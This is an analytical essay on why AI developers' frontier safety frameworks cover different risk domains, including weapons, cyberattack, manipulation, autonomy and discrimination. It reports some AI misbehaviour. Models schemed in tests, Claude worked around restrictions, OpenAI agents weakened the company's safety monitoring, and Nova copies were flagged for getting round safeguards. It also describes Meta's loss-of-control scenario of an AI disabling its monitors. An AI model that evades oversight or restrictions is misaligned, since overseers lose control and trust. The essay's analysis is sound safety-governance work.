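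A defender of the capability explanation can reply that frameworks are about future models, as the Frontier Model Forum says. Magic called its document an "AGI Readiness Policy", after artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people, so it may have written its list for the models it hoped to build. But Meta was also writing about future models. Its 2025 framework applied to forthcoming systems that would "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". If Meta expected its models to be that strong, it couldn't also leave out autonomy on the grounds that they would be weak. It did give a similar reason, though. It wanted to concentrate on the most urgent outcomes and avoid spreading its efforts across "theoretical risks" that the technology it was building might not plausibly present.

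If capability explains which risks a company covers, the company's list should also grow as its models improve. Google's and Meta's lists did grow, but OpenAI's record is mixed. In April 2025 OpenAI wrote that its systems would "soon have the capability to create meaningful risk of severe harm". In the same document it stopped tracking persuasion and moved nuclear and radiological threats to a list of research topics, but it also began tracking AI self-improvement separately from other kinds of autonomy.

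Anthropic's list changed in both directions. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the July version, sets out four thresholds:

- help with known chemical or biological weapons
- help with new ones
- misaligned AI in high-stakes settings
- automated research in key fields, including AI itself

The May 2025 version of Anthropic's framework had no separate threshold for misalignment. Anthropic was then investigating cyberattacks with a view to setting a threshold for them, but it still hasn't set one, even though models had become much better at hacking by 2026.

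A model's capability affects how deeply a company tests for a risk and how strong its safeguards are, but it explains much less about which risk domains the company lists. Meta brings in people to attack a model on cyber and chemical or biological risks only once the model performs well enough on related tasks. OpenAI requires strong safeguards before release only when a model reaches the company's "High" capability threshold.

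### Companies with the same evidence chose different lists

Developers mostly read the same research and consult overlapping groups of experts. If plausibility determined which threats they covered, their frameworks should cover nearly the same ones.

Nuclear weapons come fairly close to this pattern. OpenAI moved them to its research list because the expertise needed to build a working weapon is classified and fissile material is hard to get. Meta gave a similar reason in 2026 for treating nuclear and radiological risk as an emerging topic, saying that the obstacle is access to materials more than any knowledge a model could supply. Anthropic's limits covered all CBRN weapons in May 2025 but only chemical and biological ones by July 2026. These three companies have quite different businesses, yet all now put less emphasis on nuclear weapons, and two of them gave a reason that outside experts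 can assess. Google still covers nuclear and radiological threats, but this partial agreement is the best case for taking developers' reasons seriously.

Developers disagreed about manipulation, by contrast. Between February and September 2025, Meta published a list of risks that didn't include it, OpenAI removed it from its framework, Anthropic judged it too poorly understood to include, and Google added it. Private evidence might explain some of these differences. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) says that Google based its new limit on its own research into the mechanisms of manipulation. But Anthropic had also measured how persuasive its models were, and it decided not to include manipulation.

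The best reply to a commercial explanation is that the evidence was thin and reasonable experts disagreed about it. The Frontier Model Forum conceded that developers "rely on limited evidence" when they judge how a harm might come about, and have to avoid becoming too speculative. Meta reported that experts disagreed considerably about how AI capabilities would develop and when. Cohere called research on autonomy and weapons too immature to rely on. Two careful teams could therefore read the same few studies and make different choices without a commercial motive.

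This reply is largely right for early 2025, and it applies even to the risks that most companies covered. In April 2025 OpenAI stated that its most advanced models, even without safeguards, could not yet pose severe risks in areas such as biology or cybersecurity. Companies that covered biological weapons were therefore also preparing for something models couldn't yet do. Biological weapons and destructive cyberattacks have precedents, whereas the Frontier Model Forum describes the dangers of autonomous behaviour as "entirely novel". That may be a good reason to give the autonomy domains less weight, but it doesn't explain why Magic and Naver covered them.

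If the evidence allowed either choice, as the reply claims, then something else determined the choice, such as a team's caution, the founders' beliefs or the company's commercial position. And if developers disagreed because the evidence was thin, their lists should become more similar as the evidence improves.

### What has happened to the evidence since early 2025

The evidence has changed most for biological weapons. When Anthropic updated its policy in May 2025, all its models operated under its second level of safeguards. Later that month it released Claude Opus 4 under the stricter third level, because it could no longer rule out that the model had reached its limit for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In July 2025 OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that can carry out tasks, as having reached its "High" limit for biology and chemistry. By July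 2026 Anthropic's plan for known chemical and biological weapons was to "maintain or improve" the third-level protections.

In February 2026, GPT-5.3-Codex, which writes software, became the first model that OpenAI treated as having reached its "High" cybersecurity limit.

Reaching a limit doesn't prove that a threat is real. The companies wrote the limits themselves, and in each of these cases the developer acted as a precaution, without proof that its model could do what the limit described. A test can show that a model answers difficult laboratory questions without showing that a novice could use the answers to build a weapon. Still, these decisions are some evidence of real risk, because extra safeguards take work to build and sometimes block legitimate customers, so a company has little commercial reason to exaggerate what its model can do. The decisions also undercut any claim that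 biological and cyber risks are only theoretical, at least for developers with models of similar strength.

Evidence for the autonomy domains has moved from experiments to ordinary use. In September 2025, Axios could report only that some models had schemed and deceived in test scenarios. In October 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites during evaluations and internal use, mostly by working around a restriction instead of stopping. The same month, OpenAI described two cases in which its agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. OpenAI thought this might be harmless over-persistence but had no satisfying explanation.

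These reports are directly relevant to Meta's "plausible" criterion. One of the loss-of-control scenarios in Meta's 2026 framework is an AI system that disables or corrupts its monitors to reach its objectives. An agent that weakens monitoring to finish a task has taken an early step along that pathway, whatever its reasons. The later steps, from weakened monitoring to an irreversible catastrophe, remain conjecture. A company could still leave out the autonomy domains because it doubts those later steps, but it would be much harder to defend the omission by saying that there is nothing yet to observe.

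Evidence on manipulation has improved least. Google had developed its tests with human participants by September 2025, but it said in April 2026 that research into severe harm from manipulation was still at an early stage. The disagreement of 2025 could reasonably continue over this risk.

If better evidence drives coverage, companies should have added the autonomy domains first and manipulation later or not at all. The changes since early 2025 only partly fit this pattern. Meta added loss of control and Anthropic added misalignment in 2026, but both changes came after California's law took effect, so the law could also explain them. Google, however, added manipulation while the research on it was still weak.

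### Telling a real reason from a convenient one

A developer's stated reason can be its full reason, only part of it, or a justification written after it made the choice on other grounds. The published text can look the same in all three cases. If OpenAI had dropped a risk because it was expensive to test for, it could still have written, correctly, that the risk did not meet one of its criteria.

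OpenAI's own account suggests that the law and other companies' frameworks influence its choice of risks, alongside its own criteria. OpenAI says that it considers "relevant legal and policy mandates" when assessing which risks matter, and that other companies' frameworks helped it decide how to prioritise risks. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* serves the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, while its *Preparedness Framework* defines the company's own approach. Differences between the two documents could help show which risks OpenAI covers by choice and which it covers because of the law.

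Timing can help show whether a company used its criteria to choose risks or wrote them to fit choices it had already made. Criteria can constrain a decision if the company publishes them beforehand, but when they appear with the finished list, either explanation is possible. Meta published its criteria and its list on the same day. Ten weeks later, OpenAI introduced its criteria in the document that removed persuasion. Neither case shows bad faith, since a company has to publish its criteria at some point, but outsiders can't tell whether the criteria came first.

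Applying a criterion consistently across risks would be better evidence. OpenAI accepted "potentially irremediable" for self-improvement, so it should also ask whether the effects of mass manipulation are potentially irremediable. If they clearly aren't, it could say so and explain why. Outsiders could check this if companies published their assessments of the risks they rejected. Anthropic has taken a step in that direction by requiring its regular Risk Reports to state the criteria for choosing which catastrophic risks to assess. Outside experts could also apply a company's criteria to a set of candidate risks without seeing the company's list. The criteria would help explain the company's choices if the experts produced roughly the same list, but would be too loose to do so if the experts split on manipulation as the companies did.

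Some reasons also commit a company to reconsidering its choice. Anthropic's reason for leaving out persuasion, that it is "not yet sufficiently understood," implies that the company should revisit the choice once researchers understand persuasion better. Anthropic still has no threshold for persuasion, and Google still calls the research nascent, so the reason has held up so far. It would look like an excuse if researchers agreed on how to measure the danger and Anthropic still left persuasion out without a new argument.

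The most convincing case would be a company that followed its criteria to its own disadvantage, for example by adding a domain when its next model was already close to the limit, because that would be hard to attribute to commercial interest. It is also informative when a company changes its list of domains but not its criteria, because either the evidence has changed or something outside the criteria has. Meta came close to this in April 2026, when it added loss of control and changed only one of its four criteria, "net new".

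## Does selling to businesses explain the lists of Cohere, Amazon and NVIDIA?

Cohere, Amazon and Microsoft sell AI mainly to businesses, so if the business explanation is right, they should name harms to those customers as well as catastrophes. NVIDIA publishes models that other companies build into their products. Cohere is the clearest case because the company itself gives the business explanation.

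### Cohere's argument from its customers

In its February 2025 framework, Cohere promised to "prioritize mitigating risks most salient to enterprises". Its customers use its models to search financial records, analyse contracts and answer questions about company policy. Cohere argued that these customers consider a model safe if it doesn't produce harmful outputs and outsiders can't break into the system or its data. It added that the same model in a consumer chatbot "would result in a different risk profile".

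Cohere illustrated the point by rating four harms as they might arise inside a business:

| Harm | Cohere's example | Likelihood | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discriminatory outcome | Summarising résumés for managers who are hiring | High, because a large body of research documents it | High, because someone could lose a job opportunity |
| Insecure code | Writing code for programmers who manage a company's private data | Medium to high | Medium to high, depending on the flaw and the data |
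| Child sexual exploitation | Asking a writing assistant for stories that contain abuse | Low, because employers usually control how staff use company tools | Very high |
| Malware | Asking for code that could help spread malware | Low, for the same reason | High to very high |

Cohere rates the two accidental harms as likely and the two malicious ones as unlikely. It bases the malicious ratings entirely on employers' controls. This reasoning is reasonable for a bank employee who works under a company account and could be fired for misusing it. It is less convincing for a customer-support assistant, which Cohere also lists as a use of its models, because the user may be any customer. Businesses can offer the models they buy to the public, so the line between enterprise and consumer AI is not clear enough to support Cohere's argument.

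Cohere considers child sexual exploitation and malware unlikely among its customers but lists them in the table anyway, presumably because they would be so severe. A biological attack planned with an office assistant would also be unlikely and extremely severe, so by the same reasoning it belongs in the table. Cohere's customers therefore explain why it names discrimination and insecure code, but not why it leaves out biological weapons. For that omission, Cohere relies on a separate argument about evidence.

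### Cohere's argument from evidence

When it announced the framework, Cohere (2025) wrote that it was "not focused on speculative risks" and would concentrate on risks that are "known, measured, or observable". In the framework, Cohere applies this standard to research on AI and biological weapons. It criticizes existing studies for examining whether a model gives people access to information while ignoring the other steps in making a weapon, and for not systematically comparing models with other sources of information, such as the internet.

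Both objections are about uplift. Someone who has good instructions but lacks materials, laboratory equipment and practical skill may still be far from building a working weapon.

Cohere's framework links to *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024), a review co-written by Cohere staff. The review found that the literature did not support the idea that publicly available language models could significantly increase biological risk by providing information and helping with planning. It called biological harm from AI "a future risk rather than an immediate threat".

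Cohere's assessment was mostly fair given the evidence in early 2025, and OpenAI took a similar view of its own models that April. But Cohere's complaint about the internet was too strong, because in January 2024 OpenAI and the research institute RAND had each published a trial comparing participants who had only the internet with participants who also had a language model. Both trials were small, and neither found a statistically significant benefit from the model, which supports Cohere's doubts about the danger.

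The weaker step in Cohere's argument is leaving the risk out because the evidence is thin. Safety frameworks are largely about future models, so a framework could naturally include a "future risk" by setting a limit that today's models don't reach. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* itself recommended studying the whole chain of steps and paying more attention to models built for biology. Those are reasons to improve the tests. Cohere could have named biological weapons, said that its models were far from dangerous, and promised to test again when better methods existed.

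Cohere also applied the argument more widely than its evidence allowed. Its two specific criticisms are about biology, but it also used the general point about immature research to set aside radiological and nuclear weapons, autonomy and self-replication. Cohere's standard also has to be reapplied as the evidence changes. Several developers have since added safeguards because they couldn't rule out that their models would help people make biological weapons, so Cohere now needs to defend again an argument that was reasonable in February 2025.

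### A launch rule based on the previous model

Cohere's rule for releasing a model also differs from the capability limits in most frameworks. Cohere considers a model safe to launch when tests show "no significant regressions" from the versions it has already launched, a standard it calls its "bright line". The tests include BOLD, a public benchmark for biased language. Cohere's chief scientist makes the final decision.

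The rule suits business customers. A company that has built a product on one version of a model mostly wants to know that the next version won't be less secure or more biased. The rule also applies to every significant release, whereas a limit set far above what current models can do may not affect a decision for years.

But a rule about regressions can miss harm that comes from a model getting better. Suppose, with invented figures, that an old model and its successor each receive 1,000 requests for malware, refuse 950 and answer 50. Two of the old model's answers contain working malware, compared with 20 of the new model's. That is ten times as many, but a test of refusals would show no regression because the refusal rate hasn't changed. Cohere would catch the problem only if it also measured whether the code worked.

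The rule also uses the previous model as the standard, so if that model was unfair to some group of job applicants, an equally unfair successor can pass. Declines too small to count as significant could also add up over successive versions. A fixed limit avoids both problems, for discrimination as well as for weapons. Cohere could have set one for the harms it named while still selling to businesses.

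### Use that Cohere can't see

Cohere's private deployments create a difficulty for its own ratings. Customers run the models on their own servers or in their own part of a cloud, where Cohere "has no access to customer data or computing environments". Cohere looks for malicious requests and cuts off accounts that abuse its models where it can see how people use them, but in private deployments it asks customers to do the monitoring.

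This confidentiality is a large part of what Cohere sells, and it means that Cohere has to trust employers' controls without checking them. If an employee of a private customer used the model to write malware, Cohere might never find out. Cohere therefore lacks its best means of observing misuse in its most private product, although it wants to concentrate on risks that it can observe.

Cohere still knows who its private customers are and has contracts with them, but it has neither safeguard for the models whose weights it publishes. It released the weights of Command R+ in April 2024 and those of Command A in March 2025, a month after it published its framework. Both came with a licence that bars commercial use. The licence protects Cohere's sales, because businesses have to pay to use the models, but it does little to stop criminals, who can ignore it.

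Someone who runs Command A at home has no employer to control what they ask for, so Cohere's "low" ratings for malware and child sexual exploitation don't apply to them. The framework has no separate ratings for downloaded models, so its list fits Cohere's paying customers better than it fits everyone who can get the models. By the logic of the business explanation, this is a gap, because open-weight release increases exposure to misuse.

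### Cohere's business has changed more than its framework

Cohere has apparently not replaced its February 2025 framework, which it still describes on its website as the first published version. In July 2025, Cohere announced that it would sign the EU Code of Practice, which helps providers show compliance with the EU AI Act, and cited the same framework to describe its approach to safety (Cohere, 2025).

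Cohere has changed since then. In October 2026 it described itself as a provider of "sovereign AI for regulated industries and governments" (Cohere, 2026), meaning AI that a country or organisation can keep under its own control. It was then seeking to raise C$7 billion in a round that valued it at C$35.7 billion. The backers included Canada and NVIDIA, according to *‘Frontier fatalism’* (Dina, 2026). Cohere has also signed an agreement with the German company Aleph Alpha that gives it headquarters in Berlin and Toronto.

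These changes weaken two possible excuses for a short list. A company raising billions can afford at least a modest study of weapons risks, even if a small one might have struggled to pay for tests. Governments also have reasons to care about weapons and attacks on infrastructure that a retailer may not have. If customers determine coverage, Cohere's next framework should cover those risks more fully.

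Cohere's plan to buy AISLE, whose AI finds and repairs software flaws, raises a similar question about cyberattacks. Cohere presents the purchase as a way to make AI more secure for enterprises and governments, but attackers could also use a system that finds flaws. Cohere's framework considers a much narrower threat, an employee who asks for malware.

### Amazon names the harms that Cohere leaves out

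Amazon sells AI to many of the same kinds of customers, but its framework sets limits only for catastrophic harms. A model crosses the limit for CBRN weapons if it could guide a non-expert all the way to using one. It crosses the limit for cyberattacks if it would let a moderately skilled person, such as someone with an undergraduate's knowledge of hacking, find valuable new flaws and automate attacks on them.

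Both limits count only the help a model gives beyond public research and existing tools, and Amazon mentions internet search as an example. Cohere found that research on biological weapons lacked this comparison, and treated that as a reason to set the risk aside. Amazon made the comparison part of its definition of the risk, and then had to find a way to measure the difference.

A model reaches Amazon's limit for automated AI research if it could replace human researchers and fully automate the work of building and deploying frontier models "that will pose severe risk". Amazon's examples of severe risk are faster development of CBRN weapons and cyberattack methods, so the limit partly depends on the other two domains. On a literal reading, a model could automate all of Amazon's AI research without reaching the limit if the models it built posed no severe risk.

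Amazon's framework covers automated AI research, which is one of the autonomy domains. This is evidence against the business explanation, but weaker evidence than a loss-of-control domain would be, because Amazon is still largely concerned with people misusing the resulting models. The framework also lists no harms to customers, which is more direct evidence against the explanation.

Amazon justifies leaving out discrimination by limiting its framework to severe risks "unique to frontier AI models", which need specialised tests and safeguards. Biased hiring software existed long before frontier models, so discrimination is not unique to them. Amazon handles fairness in its broader responsible-AI programme, so it may well respond to what customers want without naming discrimination in the framework. If so, customers influence Amazon's behaviour but don't determine which risks the framework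 lists.

### What Amazon's tests found

Amazon's catastrophic domains have led to real testing. Its researchers published an evaluation of Nova Premier, then its most capable model, in July 2025 and one of Nova 2.0 Lite in January 2026. The main results were:

| Test | Nova Premier | Nova 2.0 Lite |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions on hazardous biology | 84% | 82% |
| Multiple-choice questions on hazardous chemistry | 66% | 71% |
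| Correcting errors in laboratory procedures | 48% | 49% |
| Solving problems in virology experiments, where expert virologists averaged 22% | 30% | 29% |
| 40 hacking challenges, without and with guidance | 2.5% and 7.5% | 10% and 15% |
| Amazon's conclusion in all three domains | Below the limit | Below the limit |

Nova Premier's results on biological tests were mixed. *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (Krishna, Mehrabi and colleagues, 2025) reports that the firm Nemesys Insights gave the model 120 questions chosen to reveal uplift. The model refused 17% of them, partly avoided another 18% and answered the remaining 78 directly. Experts had marked 44 of those 78 as questions it definitely should not answer. They rated the direct answers 8.7 out of 10 for accuracy but 6.6 for completeness.

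Nemesys concluded that Nova Premier routinely showed an ability that was necessary but not sufficient for reaching Amazon's limit for biological threats. The model's refusals can't have been the main protection, because it answered 61% of the questions that experts wanted it to refuse. It stayed below the limit mostly because accurate answers to questions aren't enough to produce a weapon. This supports Cohere's point about the rest of the chain, and shows that Cohere could have investigated it with little effort.

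Amazon paid for a much larger study of the next model. *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon’s Frontier Model Safety Framework* (Krishna, Memelli and colleagues, 2026) reports that Nemesys ran a red-teaming exercise with nearly 800 participants. The model stayed below the overall CBRN limit, but it meaningfully improved the scientific and technical parts of plans for radiological attacks. In response, Amazon strengthened its filters and monitoring for related topics.

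That finding is the best argument for Amazon's approach. A company that had left radiological weapons out because the research was immature would probably not have run the study, so it would not have known to strengthen its filters. But the brief published account doesn't give the size of the improvement, so outsiders can't judge how close the model came to the limit.

Nova Premier solved one of the 40 hacking challenges without guidance, and Nova 2.0 Lite solved four. Amazon calls this a 7.5% improvement, meaning percentage points. The number solved rose fourfold, but that is only three more challenges. Amazon's testers also tried Nova 2.0 Lite on Hack The Box, a training platform with simulated company networks, where it worked alone, then with extra context, and finally with a human. They found only a marginal improvement, in cloud security, and judged that the model would not help a moderately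 skilled person find and exploit valuable new flaws.

Some tests measured Amazon's safeguards together with the model's ability. In one challenge, a content filter stopped Nova Premier before it could finish a malicious file. Amazon's framework calls for tests that find the outer bounds of what a model can do, but a test with the filters on can't show them. METR, which reviewed the work on automated AI research, noticed the same problem and advised repeating some tests with the safeguards off.

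To test whether Nova Premier could automate AI research, Amazon used RE-Bench, a set of engineering tasks that a model has to complete by itself. In one task, Nova Premier had to repair a language model with a deliberately damaged part. It found the damaged part and worked out much of the damaged model's structure, but its final submission crashed. METR checked six tasks and found that every solution either didn't work or performed much worse than the reference solution.

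Amazon also placed several copies of Nova Premier in 100 simulated projects and used other models to judge their behaviour. The judges flagged 32.2% of the copies for review, compared with 17.4% for the older Nova Pro. They checked for behaviour such as unsafe tool use and attempts to get round safeguards, which relates more to misalignment than to research ability. Amazon reports that none of the behaviour crossed the framework's limits, but the framework has no limit for misalignment, so the behaviour could have been considerably worse without crossing one. The January report includes no results from such a simulation.

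METR agreed that neither model had reached the limit for automated AI research. Its conclusion about Nova 2.0 Lite relied mainly on transcripts and scores that Amazon supplied, so it was more a check on Amazon's reasoning than an independent test. Still, Amazon tested every domain it named and brought in outside reviewers for two of the three, which suggests that it acted on the list it published.

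### Amazon's move to open weights

Like Cohere, Amazon promises its customers confidentiality. It sells Nova through its cloud service Bedrock, which "does not store or review customer prompts", according to Amazon's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025). Amazon can still filter requests automatically, because Nova runs on Amazon's servers. In December 2026, it gave up that control over a new model.

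eWeek's *Amazon Scales Back Nova AI Models as Premier Nears End of Life* (2026) reported in July that Amazon planned to retire Nova Premier in September and was concentrating on a new frontier model. On 1 December Amazon (2026) released Ergo, a model for programming and other long tasks, and published its weights. Amazon said that customers wanted to run models on their own hardware and adapt them with their own data. Herrera (2026), in *Why Amazon isn’t done with AI models yet*, notes that for most of the period since ChatGPT appeared, Amazon's main value in AI had been as a host for other companies' systems.

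The release changes which of Amazon's safeguards still work. Amazon's framework lists several that are built into a model during training, such as removing dangerous data and making the model resist malicious retraining. Those remain in a downloaded copy unless someone removes them. If someone found that Ergo helped with radiological attacks, as Nova 2.0 Lite did, Amazon could strengthen the filters on its own service but not on copies that other people run.

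The framework also calls for security measures to keep unauthorised people from getting the weights of a model that reaches a limit. Amazon can't take those measures and also publish the weights, so in practice reaching a limit should rule out an open-weight release, even if Amazon could safely offer the same model through its cloud.

This probably matters most for cyberattacks. Amazon reports that Ergo scored 74.2% on DeepSWE, a programming benchmark, compared with 69.2% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Programming and hacking skills partly overlap, and OpenAI had already treated an earlier coding model as reaching its "High" limit for cybersecurity. Nova 2.0 Lite's low hacking scores are therefore a poor guide to Ergo's hacking ability.

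Ergo also provides a rare test of the business explanation, because Amazon now distributes models differently but has much the same customers. Amazon promises to revisit its framework at least once a year. If exposure shapes coverage, the next version should add harmful manipulation, which would be stronger evidence than any list from 2025. If Amazon instead relaxed its cyberattack limit to publish a stronger model, that would suggest that the cost of a blocked release mattered more.

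### Microsoft and NVIDIA

Microsoft also earns much of its AI revenue from businesses. In METR's survey, its list of risks is close to Amazon's and includes none of the accidental harms in Cohere's. Microsoft's list is slightly broader than Amazon's because its advanced autonomy domain covers more than automated research.

NVIDIA's list falls between the two. In August 2025, Simkin, Pope and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier AI Risk Assessment*, set out a process that begins by giving each model a score from 1 to 5 on three measures:

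- **Intended use.** Retail and entertainment score 1, healthcare and transport score 3, and defence scores 4.
- **Capability.** Detecting objects scores 1, discovering molecules scores 3, and a wide variety of undefined capabilities scores 5.
- **Autonomy.** A model that only responds to requests scores 1, and an agent that acts without a user's approval scores 5.

The highest of the three scores determines the model's category. A system that counts goods on a shop's shelves falls into a low category, but the same technology needs more scrutiny if it identifies surgical instruments. A model in category 5 needs a detailed assessment and the approval of an independent committee, such as NVIDIA's AI ethics committee. NVIDIA can lower a category 5 model to category 4 by testing it under defined conditions and technically restricting it to those conditions.

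NVIDIA then considers four particular hazards for frontier models, including CBRN weapons and unlawful discrimination at scale. Autonomy is not one of them, but it raises a model's category, so NVIDIA treats it as making other failures worse and not as a danger in itself.

The way NVIDIA scores hazards may help explain why discrimination appears beside weapons. Its formula is:

*risk = frequency × (duration + speed of onset) × (difficulty of detection + unpredictability)*

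Frequency runs from 1 to 4, and each of the other terms from 0.5 to 2, so the highest possible score is 64. A biased hiring model used by thousands of companies could get 4 for frequency, 2 for lasting effects, 0.5 for gradual onset, 1 for being hard to detect and 1 for being spread evenly, which gives a score of 4 × (2 + 0.5) × (1 + 1) = 20. A biological attack with a very low probability gets 1 for frequency, so even with the maximum for every other term it scores 1 × 4 × 4 = 16.

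These ratings are illustrative, and NVIDIA hasn't published its own for either hazard. But the formula has no direct measure of how many people a hazard would kill or injure, so it gives common harms a lot of weight compared with rare disasters. NVIDIA also uses the numbers loosely. In its completed example assessment, it gives disinformation a score of 49, but the nearest score the published scale can produce is 48.

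NVIDIA's models end up in shops, hospitals, factories and cars, and the company often can't know what a customer will build. Its approach of starting with the intended use and taking ordinary failures seriously therefore makes sense. Discrimination by a widely used model, for example, could appear in many products at once. NVIDIA's list also matches what the business explanation predicts.

The match is weaker evidence than it looks. NVIDIA mainly sells chips, but its framework doesn't cover the models that customers train on them. It covers NVIDIA's own model files, software packages, online interfaces and products with AI built in. NVIDIA may lose little revenue by holding back a model because it earns money from chips, but that doesn't explain its choice of hazards.

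NVIDIA also wrote that it was not developing any frontier models, which it defined as models that exceed the most advanced ones in existence. It linked its four hazards to such models and set no level of weapons or hacking ability at which it would have to stop a release, so naming the hazards committed it to very little. Amazon, by contrast, had to test Nova against the limits it had set before each release.

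NVIDIA is more candid than Cohere about published weights. It accepts that "there are fewer opportunities to mitigate potential risks" once people can download a model. In its disinformation example, the risk score falls from 49 to 5 because NVIDIA blocks harmful prompts, limits how fast people can use the model and adds hidden watermarks to its output. Someone who runs a downloaded copy can drop the first two controls and may be able to remove the watermarks. A score of 5 might be fair for the version on NVIDIA's servers, but it would be far too low for a downloaded copy.

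Discrimination is also easier to test for than most of the other hazards. NVIDIA names two public benchmarks for biased language, BBQ and BOLD, but concedes that few benchmarks directly measure frontier risks. For dangerous chemistry, it suggests adapting a test meant for other purposes. Companies may therefore name discrimination partly because they already know how to measure it. This explanation also fits Cohere's standard of "known, measured, or observable" risks.

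### Similar customers, different lists

Cohere and Amazon describe their customers in nearly the same way. Cohere mentions finance, healthcare, critical infrastructure and the public sector, and Amazon mentions government, healthcare and financial services. A hospital could buy from either company and would worry about the same failures with both, so its needs can't explain why only one of them sets a limit for biological weapons.

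Differences in technical ability don't explain why the lists differ on accidental harms either. Amazon's own researchers created BOLD, the bias benchmark that both Cohere and NVIDIA use. Amazon knew how to measure biased language but chose to leave it out of its safety framework, because it had decided that the framework was for severe risks that only frontier models create. Cohere used its framework to describe everything it does to make AI safe for customers. Much of the difference between Amazon's and Cohere's lists comes from these different purposes.

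Finer differences between Amazon's and Cohere's businesses could plausibly explain their lists. But this explanation comes after the fact, and the same differences could just as easily explain the opposite choices. Amazon earns most of its AI revenue by hosting other companies' models, so it would lose little by holding back one of its own. It also has a famous consumer brand to protect. Cohere depends on its own models and might suffer badly from a delay. Yet if Amazon had left out weapons, a defender of the business explanation could have said that Amazon depends little on its own models and so had no reason to pay for an 800-person study.

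Amazon and Cohere also differ in ways other than their customers. Amazon thanked METR for feedback on its framework and takes part in the Frontier Model Forum, while Cohere may be too small to be subject to some laws that require companies to cover catastrophic risks. Either factor could partly explain why their lists differ.

Selling to businesses is therefore compatible with Cohere's list but doesn't make it necessary. It gives Cohere a genuine and sensible reason to put discrimination and insecure code first, and its customers and investors evidently haven't demanded a longer list. But Amazon and Microsoft also sell to businesses, and both named the weapons and autonomy risks that Cohere left out. Cohere omitted those risks because it judged the evidence for them too weak, and a company with any kind of customer could have made the same judgement.

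## Does open-weight release explain Meta's list?

Cohere and Amazon both sell to businesses, but their lists of risks are quite different. Open-weight release might constrain a developer's list more, because nobody can monitor or recall a model once other people have downloaded it. Meta is the best company for testing this because its release practices and its list of risks changed over the same period. It published the weights of its Llama models for years, released a closed model in April 2026, and went back to publishing weights that August.

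### The 2025 list

In February 2025 Meta named two risk domains, cyberattack and chemical and biological weapons. In the same document it wrote that it intended to "continue to openly release models". Each domain contained three outcomes that Meta wanted to prevent:

- **Cyberattack.** A model breaks into a well-defended corporate network without human help, finds and exploits unknown software flaws before defenders can fix them, or runs scams that cause widespread economic damage.
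- **Chemical and biological weapons.** A model helps people with little or moderate skill make known weapons of medium impact, helps skilled groups make known biological weapons of high impact, or helps them develop new ones.

In all six, a person misuses a model. Deception by the model itself appears in the framework only as something that might make test results unreliable.

One charitable explanation for this list is that Meta concentrated on the misuse it would be least able to stop after releasing a model's weights. Some of the safeguards it listed in 2025, such as filtering for misuse and blocking users in certain countries, work on a hosted service but not on a copy that someone runs on their own computer. A developer that is about to lose those safeguards has good reason to examine weapons and hacking risks closely before it releases the weights.

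The less charitable reading is that Meta kept the list short so that fewer risks could block a release. Its rule for models rated "high" risk was "Do not release". Each extra domain would have added another way to get that rating, and tests for loss of control were immature enough that a bad result might have been hard to interpret or dispute.

Meta named biological weapons and cyberattack, the domains most likely to block an open release, which counts against the less charitable reading. By July 2026, it couldn't rule out a high rating for its newest model in either domain, while it rated loss of control "moderate or lower". A company that only wanted to avoid obstacles to release should have named loss of control and left out biology. Meta could plausibly have included biological weapons because leaving them out would have looked bad when nearly every other developer covered them. In that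 case, other companies' lists explain Meta's choice better than its release strategy does.

The charitable reading doesn't easily explain why Meta left out harmful manipulation, which a developer also can't monitor in downloaded copies. Under the business explanation, an open-weight developer would name manipulation and all CBRN weapons, but Meta also left out radiological and nuclear weapons.

Meta may have included scams for a different commercial reason. Criminals run them through social networks and messaging apps, and Meta owns several of the largest. But election manipulation happens on the same platforms, so this explanation would predict that Meta included it too, and it didn't.

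### What changed in April 2026

Meta published its second framework on 7 April 2026 and the next day released Muse Spark, which people could use only through Meta's own products. Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) describes the release as a clean break from Llama, which had received middling reviews and rankings.

| | February 2025 | April 2026 |
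|---|---|---|
| Risk domains | Cyberattack; chemical and biological weapons | The same two, and loss of control |
| Risks under study | None listed | Radiological and nuclear weapons; AI that controls machines such as drones |
| High rating | The model gives "significant uplift" towards a threat scenario | Deploying the model could "substantially contribute" to a threat scenario |
| What a high rating requires | "Do not release", and reduce the risk to moderate | "Deploy with mitigations", once they reduce the risk to moderate or lower |
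| Critical rating | The model would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario, and Meta can't mitigate the risk | Continued development could substantially contribute to a scenario, or deployment could uniquely enable one and Meta can't mitigate the risk |
| What a critical rating requires | "Stop development" | "Develop with mitigations" |

Under the 2025 wording, a model "uniquely enabled" an attack only if the attack would not happen without that model. Suppose a group planning a chemical attack could get equally good help from Meta's model or from two rival chatbots. Meta's model wouldn't uniquely enable the attack, because the group could use a rival's instead. It could still "substantially contribute", which only requires the model to be a material factor. The old wording therefore suited a developer whose models trailed the leaders, since a competitor's model could usually provide the same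 help.

Meta slightly overstates this change in its revision log. It lists "substantially contribute" as replacing "uniquely enable" in both the high and critical ratings, but a high rating already required only "significant uplift" in 2025, so the wording changed more for the critical rating.

More models can now get a critical rating, but the ratings seem less likely to hold a model back. We would expect a company worried about blocked releases to loosen a limit as its models approach it, and Meta's changes roughly fit that pattern. Meta replaced "Do not release" with "Deploy with mitigations" one day before it launched a model that it had rated, without safeguards, as high risk for chemical and biological weapons.

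Even so, much of the loosening is a change of labels. The 2025 framework also told staff to reduce a high risk to moderate, and described restrictions on release as lasting until Meta could mitigate the risk. Meta could arguably have released Muse Spark under either version, though the first would probably have made the decision more awkward to defend. The timing is also weak evidence about open weights, because the model that benefited was closed.

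Meta added loss of control to its framework in 2026, though its four criteria for choosing risks had barely changed since the 2025 version. Something else must have changed, either in the evidence or at the company.

### Two ways to lose control

Meta's definition of loss of control covers only cases where people can't feasibly regain control of an AI system that could have a large effect on the world. Meta asked which controls would have to fail before this could lead to a catastrophe, and chose two that it thought it could measure. It didn't try to list the catastrophes themselves.

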